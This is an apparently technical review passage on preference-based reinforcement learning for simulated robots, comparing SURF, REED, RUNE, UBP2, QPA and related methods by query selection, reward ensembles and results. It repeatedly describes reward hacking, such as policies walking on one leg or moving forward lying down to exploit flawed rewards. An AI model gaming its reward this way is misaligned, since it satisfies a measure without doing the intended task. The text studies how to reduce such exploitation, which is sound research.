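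In the scripted experiments, the labels and the evaluation both come from the benchmark's reward, so a one-legged gait that scores 1,000 counts as a complete success. PEBBLE's scores on Walker-walk therefore show that it recovers the benchmark's reward from comparisons, including that reward's failure to penalize walking on one leg.

### More from each label: SURF and REED

Much of the work that followed PEBBLE tried to reduce the number of labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) kept PEBBLE's algorithm and gave the reward model extra training data.

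SURF adds the reward model's own prediction to the training data, as if the teacher had given it, when the model is at least 99% or 99.9% confident, depending on the task, that one unlabelled segment beats another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the segments' total predicted rewards must differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9, respectively, to reach that confidence. SURF also crops each labelled pair, cutting 60-step segments to between 45 and 55 steps at random starting points. The teacher would probably still prefer the same segment, so one answer yields many slightly different examples.

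With 400 queries on the window-opening task, SURF did as well as SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with the same budget was far behind. PEBBLE had needed about six times as many queries. On Walker, SURF's advantage was largest with only 50 or 100 queries. These results are averages of true performance over five runs with a scripted teacher, so SURF's self-made labels evidently did more good than harm. But unlike the teacher's labels, they add no outside information about which behaviour is better, which creates a particular risk of overoptimization. If the reward model is confidently wrong about some new behaviour, its prediction can pass the confidence threshold and become a training label that makes the model more confident still.

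REED gets its extra data from the robot's movements. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained part of the reward network to encode a state and action so that a simple layer could predict the next state's encoding. Every stored step can serve as an example, with or without a label. The reward is a linear function of the same encoding, so actions with similar outcomes tend to get similar rewards.

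The distillation version trains each prediction to match the encoding of the actual next state, and the contrastive version also trains the model to distinguish that state from others in the batch. The table gives true return as a fraction of what SAC achieved with the true reward. The figures are averages over all of training and ten runs, so slow early learning lowers them even if the final policy is good.

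| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The 0.83 for Quadruped-walk comes from the full results and agrees with the abstract, but the paper's summary table gives 0.31. Metcalf and colleagues also say that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 on all three tasks. The claim is true of PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk but not on Walker-walk or Cheetah-run, although the improvement at 50 labels is large on all three.

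REED helped less on the robot arms. The distillation version often collapsed, because successive states looked so alike that the network could satisfy its objective by encoding them all the same way. The contrastive version raised the score for pressing a button from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels, but made almost no difference with 10,000.

REED is relevant to overoptimization because the reward network trains on the states the policy currently visits, even those the teacher has never judged. With few labels, its rewards for stored steps also changed less between updates than PEBBLE's did, so relabelling disturbed the policy less. With 500 or more labels, there was little difference. However, the network can't learn which outcomes the teacher wants from data on how the world moves. For example, it can't learn from how blocks slide that two metres is too far.

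Metcalf and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with a teacher that gave the wrong answer to one query in ten. Extra labels helped much less with this teacher. On Quadruped-walk, going from 50 labels to 2,000 raised PEBBLE's score from 0.38 to 0.94 with an error-free teacher, but only from 0.40 to 0.55 with the error-prone one.

### PEBBLE as a baseline

PEBBLE is a common baseline because its code is public, released with B-Pref. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs PEBBLE with unchanged settings and gives both it and the new method 100 labels on Walker and 1,000 for opening a door. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) uses a similar design for robots that move among people, combining curiosity-driven exploration, SAC and relabelling of old experience with each new reward model.

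Small label budgets limit what such comparisons can show. In tests by Metcalf and colleagues, PEBBLE scored only 0.34 on Walker-walk with 100 labels, which leaves a new method plenty of room to do better. A higher true return at that budget may mean that the policy exploits its reward less, or just that the reward model learned the task sooner.

More labels do not always fix PEBBLE's failures, even when the teacher is reliable. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) starts from a reward model trained on related tasks and adapts it to a new one. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run at a given speed, this approach needed only about 100 queries, while PEBBLE did far worse with 1,000, whichever query schedule it used. As with the block's target distance, more speed is better only up to a point, but the comparison does not show whether PEBBLE's cheetah overshot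 its target or failed in some other way.

Hosseini and colleagues extended PEBBLE with a method that learns how far to trust each of several teachers, and compared it with the original. Most of the simulated teachers were reliable, but some answered at random or systematically chose the worse segment. PEBBLE gives every label the same weight, and its policies collapsed under these conditions. The new method learned strong policies on four locomotion and robot-arm tasks by ignoring the random teachers and reversing the answers of those that chose the worse segment.

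## Choosing queries by disagreement among reward models

After 200,000 steps, a robot training with PEBBLE has stored enough experience for 4,000 separate 50-step clips, which can form about eight million pairs. The teacher will judge a few hundred or a few thousand of these pairs. Choosing them at random wastes some of the teacher's time, because the reward model may already predict many of the answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues used the disagreement rule to try to avoid this waste. The rule is still popular, although the evidence that it beats random choice is mixed.

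### How the rule works

Reward models that fit the same labels can extrapolate differently, so the rule treats a wide spread in their predictions as a sign that labels are missing.

1. Train several reward models, typically three, on the labels collected so far.
2. Draw many more candidate pairs of clips than the teacher will see.
3. Use each model to predict the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip of each pair.
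4. Compute the variance of those predictions, and show the teacher the pairs where it is highest.

For $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

The models must differ in some way, or they would never disagree. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on its own set of labels, drawn with replacement from the full set and equal to it in size, so each set repeated some labels and left out a little over a third. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained all their models on the same labels but started each from different random weights and fed it the labels in different random batches.

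PEBBLE normally uses a simpler rule called entropy sampling, which needs only one reward model. It selects the pairs whose predicted probability $p$ is closest to 50%, where the entropy

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

### An example with three models

The table shows both rules applied to three pairs of clips. Entropy is computed from the average prediction, and the last column shows another measure, information gain.

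| Predictions of the three models | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

When the predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is high, so the disagreement rule selects the pair. The teacher's answer will contradict at least one model, whichever clip the teacher prefers.

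If three reward models each predict a 0.5 probability that one clip is preferred to the other, their predictions have zero variance but maximal entropy, so entropy sampling selects the pair and the disagreement rule does not. If the clips are equally good, a teacher who has to pick one will pick at random, and the query is wasted. But if the teacher would notice a difference that all three models fail to detect, the query is useful.

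Suppose all three models predict 0.95 but the teacher would prefer the other clip. The variance is zero and the entropy is low, so neither rule selects the pair, although the teacher's answer would correct all three models.

Errors that all the reward models share are especially important for overoptimization because the policy usually trains on the average of the models' rewards. Averaging reduces a false high score from one model, but not one that all the models give. Training therefore tends to move the robot toward shared errors, which disagreement cannot reveal.

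Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Information gain measures how much the answer to a query is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. Like variance, it is zero whenever the models agree, but the two measures can rank pairs differently. Predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.0067, compared with 0.0053 for 0.99, 0.95 and 0.82. But the information gain is 0.019 bits for the first set and 0.053 bits for the second, because a small difference between probabilities near 0 or 1 reflects a large difference in predicted reward.

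### Which pushes would the rule ask about?

In the block-pushing example, the labels covered pushes of up to 0.8 metres, and the ideal push was one metre. Suppose three reward models all give a push of $x$ metres a score of $x$, for pushes of up to one metre. Beyond that, model A's score keeps rising, model B's stays at 1, and model C's falls back to 0 at two metres, as the true reward does.

For a 0.8-metre push against a 2-metre push, the three models predict a 23%, 45% and 69% chance that the shorter push is preferred, which gives a variance of 0.035. For a 1.8-metre push against a 2-metre push, they predict 45%, 50% and 55%, and the variance is about twenty times smaller. The disagreement rule therefore favours comparing a short push with a long one, which helps correct the height of the learned reward as well as its slope.

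This works only because the models extrapolate differently. If the rewards predicted by all three kept rising like model A's, the predictions for long pushes would have zero variance, and the queries would go to short pushes instead if the models disagreed even slightly about those. Random queries would still include some long pushes once the robot had made them.

The answer to a high-variance query also may not change what the robot does. The models might disagree about which of two ways of falling over is better while scoring both far below walking. A label would then make the reward model more accurate without improving the policy. Ideally, a rule would choose the query with the highest expected value of information, which is the expected improvement in the robot's behaviour after it learns from the answer. Lee and colleagues explain in PEBBLE that computing this is intractable because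 it requires an average over everything the updated policy might do. Disagreement is a crude substitute, and later experiments showed that it often selects clips unlike the policy's current behaviour.

### Disagreement against random choice

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing by disagreement with random queries in their 2017 ablations, and report that choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that it did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they chose queries at random. They give no scores for this comparison. Their agents began by imitating human players, which may have made even randomly chosen clips informative.

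In tests of PEBBLE on the four-legged Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found over ten runs that disagreement and entropy sampling both did better than random queries. Neither rule did better than random queries on Walker and Cheetah, which they describe as relatively simple. Random queries may already give the reward model most of the information it needs on these two robots, leaving little room for a better rule to help.

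B-Pref tests more rules and several kinds of scripted teacher. Each imperfect teacher changes one thing about the error-free script.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true rewards |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Drops the pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
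| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step between it and the end of the clip |

The Myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step clip only 0.6% as much weight as the last. The thresholds for the Skip and Equal teachers depend on the current policy's average return, so the Skip teacher's threshold rises as the robot improves.

Besides random choice, disagreement and entropy, Lee and colleagues tested coverage sampling, which looks for pairs that differ from one another. Ranking pairs one at a time may select pairs that are all nearly alike. They also combined coverage with disagreement and with entropy. On Quadruped, again over ten runs, disagreement and entropy on their own gave the best returns. The rules that included coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

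With the Equal teacher and 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other sampling rules but still led to higher returns. A tie can help correct the learned reward. For example, pushes of 0.8 and 1.2 metres both have a true reward of 0.8, but the learned reward $r(x) = x$ gives the longer one a 60% chance of being preferred. Fitting the model to a tie between them lowers the longer push's score relative to the shorter one's.

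These are careful comparisons, but both gains come from the same simulated robot and largely the same researchers. A broader comparison from September 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, covers 12 tasks with fixed datasets and a budget of 60 queries. It tests five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including an ensemble of five models. Information gain was the only rule for choosing queries with which all five methods did at least as well as with random queries. Disagreement and entropy each made at least one method do worse.

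That comparison measured how well the reward models predicted held-out labels. When the researchers trained policies on the rewards learned with information gain, all five methods produced similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. On these tasks, predicting the teacher's answers more accurately did not clearly lead to better behaviour.

### Seeking uncertain states or avoiding them

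Choosing queries by disagreement leaves the policy's reward unchanged. Researchers also use disagreement to alter the reward itself:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \beta\, \mathrm{sd}(s,a)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the models' rewards for a state and action, and $\mathrm{sd}$ is their standard deviation. A positive $\beta$ draws the policy toward states where the models disagree, and a negative $\beta$ keeps it away from them. Disagreement is now measured over rewards instead of predicted preferences, which can give a different result. If one model's rewards are all 0.5 higher than another's, the two predict the same preference for every pair of equally long clips, but their rewards still have a nonzero standard deviation.

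The three block-pushing models give an average reward of 1 for every push between one and two metres, so the average gives the robot no reason to prefer any of these pushes. The standard deviation across the models rises from 0 at one metre to 0.82 at two. A bonus for this deviation therefore makes the robot push the block two metres, while a penalty makes it stop at one.

The bonus makes sense while the teacher is still answering queries. The robot's long pushes can appear in the next queries, the teacher rejects them, and the models converge on low rewards for them. The bonus then disappears and the robot returns to shorter pushes. The bad pushes it has made do little harm in simulation but could cause damage on a physical robot. If the queries have stopped, the models continue to disagree, and the bonus keeps rewarding the robot for pushing too far.

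Penalizing disagreement is safer when the reward is frozen or the dataset is fixed, because no further labels will resolve the disagreement. During live querying, a penalty can prevent useful discoveries. If the three models had begun to disagree at 0.8 metres, a strong penalty would have kept the robot from trying the one-metre push, and the teacher could not have confirmed that this push was better.

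#### Bonuses: RUNE and UBP2

RUNE, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a small bonus to PEBBLE's reward, equal to a weight $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the reward models' predictions. With three models whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.94. Since $\beta$ starts at 0.05, the bonus is never more than 0.047 per step. During training, $\beta$ halves about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps, depending on the setting. RUNE also recomputes the stored bonuses whenever the reward models change, so a new label can remove the bonus from old experience.

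The table gives final success rates on some of the simulated robot-arm tasks, with standard deviations over five runs. Both methods used disagreement to choose queries, so they differ only in the bonus.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
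| Door unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Window close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

RUNE did at least as well as PEBBLE on every task and budget tested, but some of the gains are uncertain. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce a result of 0.80 ± 0.40, so an improvement from 0.80 to 1.00 may depend on a single run.

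Liang and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true one on the door-opening task. They used the EPIC distance, which is designed to ignore differences between rewards that do not affect which policy is best. RUNE's reward was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's. However, they measured the distance on states and actions from a random policy. A trained policy would exploit the reward in states that a random one rarely reaches, so this result provides little evidence about overoptimization.

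*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement more widely, to help choose the robot's actions. Before each action, the robot uses learned models of its own movement to simulate many possible action sequences. It scores each sequence by the predicted reward plus bonuses for disagreement about the reward, the movement and the long-term value. When the query budget runs out, the robot stops planning with bonuses and switches to a learned policy.

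Across ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2 averaged 76.1% success, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 62.6% for the same planner when it did not use uncertainty. These are averages over a million training steps, so they favour methods that learn early.

The reward bonus contributed little to this result. Without it, UBP2 still averaged 75.5%, and its success rate at opening a door rose from 70.7% to 84.5%. Adding the reward bonus to a version with only the movement bonus raised the average by 3.5 points, but adding it to a version with only the value bonus lowered the average by 2.7 points. With five runs per task, these ablations give no clear evidence that seeking reward uncertainty helped once the robot had another exploration bonus.

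UBP2's choice of queries mattered more. It favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high disagreement, and without this rule the average fell to 69.3%. Nabail and colleagues also found that the rule beat plain disagreement and entropy sampling on difficult tasks. It is a sensible way to look for exploitable errors, because a policy is more likely to reach states with high learned rewards, but it misses a false high reward on which all the models agree.

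Similar bonuses have reached other kinds of robot. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) gives a drone extra reward where its reward models disagree.

#### Penalties

Penalties for uncertainty are common when a robot learns from recorded data. MOPO, which Nabail and colleagues contrast with RUNE, lowers the reward where its predictions of the robot's movement are uncertain, which discourages the policy from straying from the behaviour in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar idea to human judgements, reducing the reward during Q-learning where annotations vary. This variation differs from disagreement among models, which more labels can reduce, because people may keep disagreeing about a behaviour however many labels they give.

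### Does disagreement track the error?

Choosing queries by disagreement requires only that disagreement roughly rank the reward errors, with the worst near the top. Subtracting disagreement from the reward as a penalty also requires its size to be about right. If a reward is too high by 1 and the models' standard deviation is 0.1, subtracting one standard deviation removes only a tenth of the error.

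*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests an ensemble that predicts the movement of a four-legged robot, and whose disagreement a training method subtracts from the reward. Predictions with more disagreement reliably had larger errors, but even one step ahead, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied. Over longer predictions, the released software adds to this gap by feeding the ensemble's average prediction back to every model, which keeps the disagreement from growing along with the error. The study trained no policy, so it does not show how much harm underestimating the error would do. A reward ensemble could also behave differently from one that predicts movement.

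*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns language models, argues that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance reflects what the reward model has yet to learn. The usual training loss makes that kind of variance harder to estimate, because a teacher who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same preference label.

Reward ensembles have shown some encouraging results in control tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* measures the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the teacher's answer, on one two-legged walking dataset. Over three runs, an ensemble of five reward models trained on actively chosen queries had the best score of the methods tested. But the held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. A more direct test would use a scripted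 teacher to compare the ensemble's disagreement with the true reward error in states the policy visits late in training.

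## Asking about what the robot does now: QPA and Proximal Policy Exploration

Choosing queries by disagreement often does no better than choosing them at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to both methods drawing on a store of past experience, much of which shows behaviour the robot has since abandoned. A label on an old clip may make the reward model more accurate overall but contribute little to the next change in the policy. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. In their example, a robot is learning to grasp blocks while its teacher, who has been watching other clips, tells it not to hurt people, which is good advice but doesn't help it grasp.

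The 2017 method largely avoided the problem because its candidate pairs came from the policy's latest experience. PEBBLE introduced the problem with its replay buffer. To fix this, Hu and colleagues propose query-policy alignment (QPA), which keeps the buffer for training the policy but queries the teacher only about recent behaviour.

### Queries in the wrong place

Hu and colleagues first looked for misalignment in a task simple enough to draw. A point starts at (1, 1) on a flat square and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most one unit in each coordinate per step. The best route is a straight diagonal of nine steps. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal:

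$$r = -\sqrt{(x-10)^2 + (y-10)^2}$$

Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with eight labels, requested one at a time, for segments of five steps. They always chose the first query at random. After that, they chose queries at random from stored experience in one version, by disagreement in another, and at random from only recent experience in a third. They then plotted some of the early queries over the region the policy was visiting. Most of the random and disagreement queries fell outside that region. The queries from recent experience fell inside it, and the policy trained with them learned much better.

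The comparison between the two random rules is the most useful, since they differ only in how old the clips are. Still, the demonstration is small, with eight labels and a few plotted pairs.

Hu and colleagues looked for the same pattern on three locomotion tasks, Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. Each time PEBBLE queried the teacher, they computed how likely the current policy was to produce the queried clips, and found that the likelihood was low. Choosing recent clips instead raised it substantially, and the true return rose too. But this likelihood depends on the actions the policy would take in given states, so a clip can score well even if the policy never reaches the states it shows. The plots from the navigation task are therefore more direct evidence of which states the policy visits.

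*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, which introduces the PoLiCER method, also attributes the failure of many selection rules to outdated clips.

### How QPA works

QPA changes about 20 lines of PEBBLE's code, and the main change is a smaller pool of candidate clips. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE drew its queries from the latest 100 trajectories, while QPA on most tasks drew at random from the latest ten. On the Walker tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the teacher answered queries every 20,000 steps, so QPA's clips came from the second half of the experience gathered since the previous session, while PEBBLE's could be five sessions old.

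Collecting new trajectories with the current policy before each session would give a perfect match, but it would take extra robot time. Using ten stored trajectories takes none, and the policies that produced them differ only slightly from the current one.

QPA also draws half of each training batch for the Q-function from the recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer, which Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. If the buffer holds 200 episodes and a batch has 1,024 steps, uniform sampling would take about 51 steps from the latest ten episodes, while hybrid replay would take about 538. The Q-function therefore trains mostly on the behaviour the teacher has just judged. The half drawn from the whole buffer keeps the benefit of reusing older experience, and QPA still relabels the whole buffer when the reward model changes.

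To get more training data from each answer, QPA takes 20 pairs of shorter clips, each 35 to 45 steps long, from every labelled pair of 50-step segments and gives them all the original label. SURF made only one such crop per label. Cropping can produce false labels. If a robot walks well for 40 steps and falls in the last ten, the teacher may prefer the other segment because of the fall. A crop that ends before the fall is then still labelled as the worse clip, even though it shows only good walking.

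QPA needs only one reward model because it never computes disagreement between models. Training only one saves a lot of computation if the model is large, but without other models' scores to average in, a false high score affects the policy in full.

### What the error bound assumes

Hu and colleagues support the design with a short mathematical argument. Let $d^\pi$ be the visitation distribution of the current policy $\pi$. Write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the learned one. $Q^\pi_r$ and $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ are the exact values of following the policy under each reward, and $\hat Q$ is the Q-function's estimate. The argument begins with two assumptions about average errors:

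$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left|\hat r - r\right| \le \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left|Q^\pi_{\hat r} - \hat Q\right| \le \alpha$$

It concludes that

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left|Q^\pi_r - \hat Q\right| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The reward model's average error is at most $\epsilon$ per step. Adding that error over all future steps, with each step discounted by $\gamma$, gives $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can make the values wrong by 1. The Q-function's error adds at most $\alpha$. Recent queries are meant to reduce $\epsilon$, and hybrid replay to reduce $\alpha$.

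The bound assumes that the errors are small, so it cannot show that recent queries make them small. It also requires the two rewards to share a scale and an offset, which comparisons do not determine. In episodes of fixed length, a reward model that equals the true reward plus 0.5 would train the same policy as the true reward, yet $\epsilon$ would be 0.5 and the bound 50. The proof also assumes that the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones. That is reasonable if $d^\pi$ weights every step of a long episode equally, but not if it gives later steps less weight, as it often does in theoretical work.

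The bound's most important limit for overoptimization is that it averages over what the current policy does. SAC moves the policy toward actions with high Q-values, including actions it now takes rarely. Suppose the reward model overrates one action by 1, and the policy takes that action once in a thousand steps. This adds only 0.001 to $\epsilon$. If training then makes the policy take the action at every step, $\epsilon$ rises to 1 and the bound to 100. So the bound applies to how accurately the Q-function evaluates the current policy and gives no guarantee about the next one. Hu and colleagues fairly describe it as an intuitive explanation.

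### Results on nine tasks

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks. An error-free scripted teacher gave every method the same number of labels on the same schedule. PEBBLE and SURF chose their queries by disagreement among three reward models.

The first six rows of the table give true return, and the last three give the success rate in per cent. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

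| Task | Labels | SAC with the true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 949 ± 22 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 832 ± 22 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 812 ± 60 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 925 ± 20 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 660 ± 129 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 |
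| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 503 ± 86 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 100 ± 0 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 92 ± 17 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task. Its lead was clearest on Walker-walk, where it doubled PEBBLE's return. With 60 labels, QPA scored 672 on that task, more than PEBBLE's 571 with 150 labels. QPA's lead over SURF there shrank from 192 points with 100 labels to 32 with 150. On the robot arms, QPA was five to seven points ahead of PEBBLE, which means little when most of the standard deviations are around 40.

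Querying recent behavior did not make up for having too few labels. With 5,000 labels on Humanoid-stand instead of 10,000, QPA's return was only 79, compared with 28 for PEBBLE.

To find out which parts of QPA mattered, Hu and colleagues added them to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries alone improved the final results, but QPA needed both recent queries and hybrid replay to reach its full performance. The extra sub-clips usually helped, though not on every task. Switching to recent queries changed two things at once, however, because PEBBLE's original queries were older and chosen by disagreement, while the new ones were recent and chosen at random. Disagreement might still be useful for choosing among recent clips.

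Feng and colleagues (2025) tried that combination in *DUO*. Their method looks for clips that are relevant to the current policy and about which the reward model is uncertain, then clusters them to keep the queries varied. They report better results than earlier methods with the same number of queries on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

### How recent is recent enough?

A smaller pool of trajectories keeps the queries closer to the current policy but also makes them more alike. Hu and colleagues tried pools of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories on locomotion tasks. Five did not always do better than ten, perhaps because answers about such similar clips carry less information. On Quadruped-run, a pool of 50 brought no improvement. They used 30 or 60 trajectories for the robot-arm tasks, so ten is a task-specific setting.

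Hu and colleagues also tested whether the teacher should spend some time on older behaviour. In two versions of QPA, 20% and 50% of the queries came from the whole replay buffer, and the rest came from recent trajectories as usual. Performance declined on the locomotion tasks, though they show this only as learning curves, without final numbers. They argue that the whole buffer contains good behaviour only by chance, so searching it wastes labels.

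The result is good evidence against asking about the robot's past behaviour. It is weaker evidence against asking about unfamiliar behaviour in general, because most of a replay buffer records earlier and usually worse policies. A push of 0.2 metres from the first minutes of training and a first attempt at 1.1 metres may both be unlikely under the current policy, but only the second shows what the robot could learn to do next.

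An outside comparison is less favourable to QPA. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its own method against QPA on six robot-arm tasks, again with a scripted teacher and five runs. The table gives success rates after a million steps.

| Task | PEBBLE | QPA | SENIOR, built on PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Window close | 60% | 26% | 98% |
| Handle press | 42% | 80% | 94% |
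| Window open | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Door open | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Door unlock | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 86% |

QPA did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle and much worse at closing a window, and their averages were equal. With five runs, one complete failure lowers a success rate by 20 points, so neither result is very reliable. But together with the narrow leads that Hu and colleagues found for QPA on robot arms, these results suggest that its advantage is mainly in locomotion.

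Hu and colleagues also ran a small test on Cheetah-run in which two of the researchers answered 100 queries, and QPA again learned better than PEBBLE. The human labels also avoided a fault in the benchmark's reward, which counts only forward speed. The scripted teacher therefore ranks a cheetah that moves forward while lying down above one that stands still, though a person would usually reject the one lying down. Policies trained on the scripted teacher's answers sometimes rolled over. Like PEBBLE's one-legged Walker, these policies exploited a flaw in the hand-written reward, so the test does not measure exploitation of the learned one.

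### The stall after the last label

On the two Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward. QPA's progress stalled when the labels ran out at roughly 300,000 steps. SAC then overtook it and finished at 925 on Quadruped-walk, compared with 670 for QPA.

A plausible reason is that the reward model was accurate around the policy's behaviour at the last query session, and further training moved the policy away from that behaviour. But QPA also switched from hybrid replay back to uniform sampling once the last label had arrived, so recent experience no longer got extra weight in training the Q-function. Hu and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

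In a longer test, the teacher kept answering queries throughout training, and QPA often learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward. On Quadruped-run, it also reached a higher score. These runs used more labels in total and also collected them later in training. Spreading the original 1,000 labels over the whole run, with hybrid replay kept on, would show whether timing alone prevents the stall.

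The stall fits half the definition of overoptimization, since the true return stopped rising. Hu and colleagues report only true returns and success rates, so we do not know whether the learned return kept rising. They also do not measure the reward model's accuracy.

QPA's early speed also complicates the argument from the error bound. In the navigation task, the learned reward differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strictly and guided the point to the goal more effectively. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reward fitted to whole segments can capture some of an action's later consequences. If so, a learned reward can have a large $\epsilon$ and still be easier to learn from than the true reward. The errors that matter most for exploitation are those that rank a bad new behaviour above a good one.

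### What happens just outside the labels

Recent clips show how the policy behaves now, but its next update will change that behavior. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how reliable reward models remain as the policy changes. Models trained on a fixed set of labels were reliable on trajectories like the labelled ones, but less reliable on the unfamiliar trajectories that an exploring policy produced. Errors on trajectories close to the current policy's behavior directly misguided its next updates.

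The block-pushing example shows how abruptly accuracy can fall. From pushes of up to 0.8 metres, the reward model learned that longer is always better, although the true reward peaks at one metre. If a test draws pairs of pushes evenly from different ranges, the learned reward ranks these shares of them correctly:

| Range of pushes | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 metres (labelled) | 100% |
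| 0.8 to 1.2 metres | 50% |
| 1 to 2 metres | 0% |

The reward model would rank every new test pair from the labelled range correctly, but just beyond that range it does no better than chance. A policy that now pushes 0.8 metres is about to train on the rewards the model predicts there.

The finding by Zhu and colleagues bears more directly on reward accuracy than the evidence for QPA, which consists of returns, likelihoods and plots of where the queries fell. However, their finding concerns a fixed set of labels. Continued querying reduces the problem by adding labels, but the problem returns for a while in each gap between query sessions. On Walker, QPA gets no new labels for 20,000 steps at a time while the policy keeps changing.

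### Exploring one step ahead

Zhu and colleagues propose Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE), which tries to collect labels around the current policy before training changes that policy. One part of the method extends the robot's exploration into rarely sampled regions close to its current behaviour. The other part mixes the queries so that the teacher sees some trajectories that resemble those already labelled and some that do not.

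Suppose the robot now pushes the block 0.8 metres, and training between two query sessions can change that distance by up to 0.4 metres. With QPA, training on the faulty reward first lengthens the pushes to 1.2 metres. The next queries show these longer pushes, the teacher prefers the shorter ones among them, and training on the refitted reward starts to reduce the distance. A method that explores ahead has the robot try a few pushes between 0.8 and 1.2 metres while its policy still produces mostly 0.8-metre pushes. The reward model can then learn that the teacher prefers 1 metre to 1.2 before the policy trains on the mistake.

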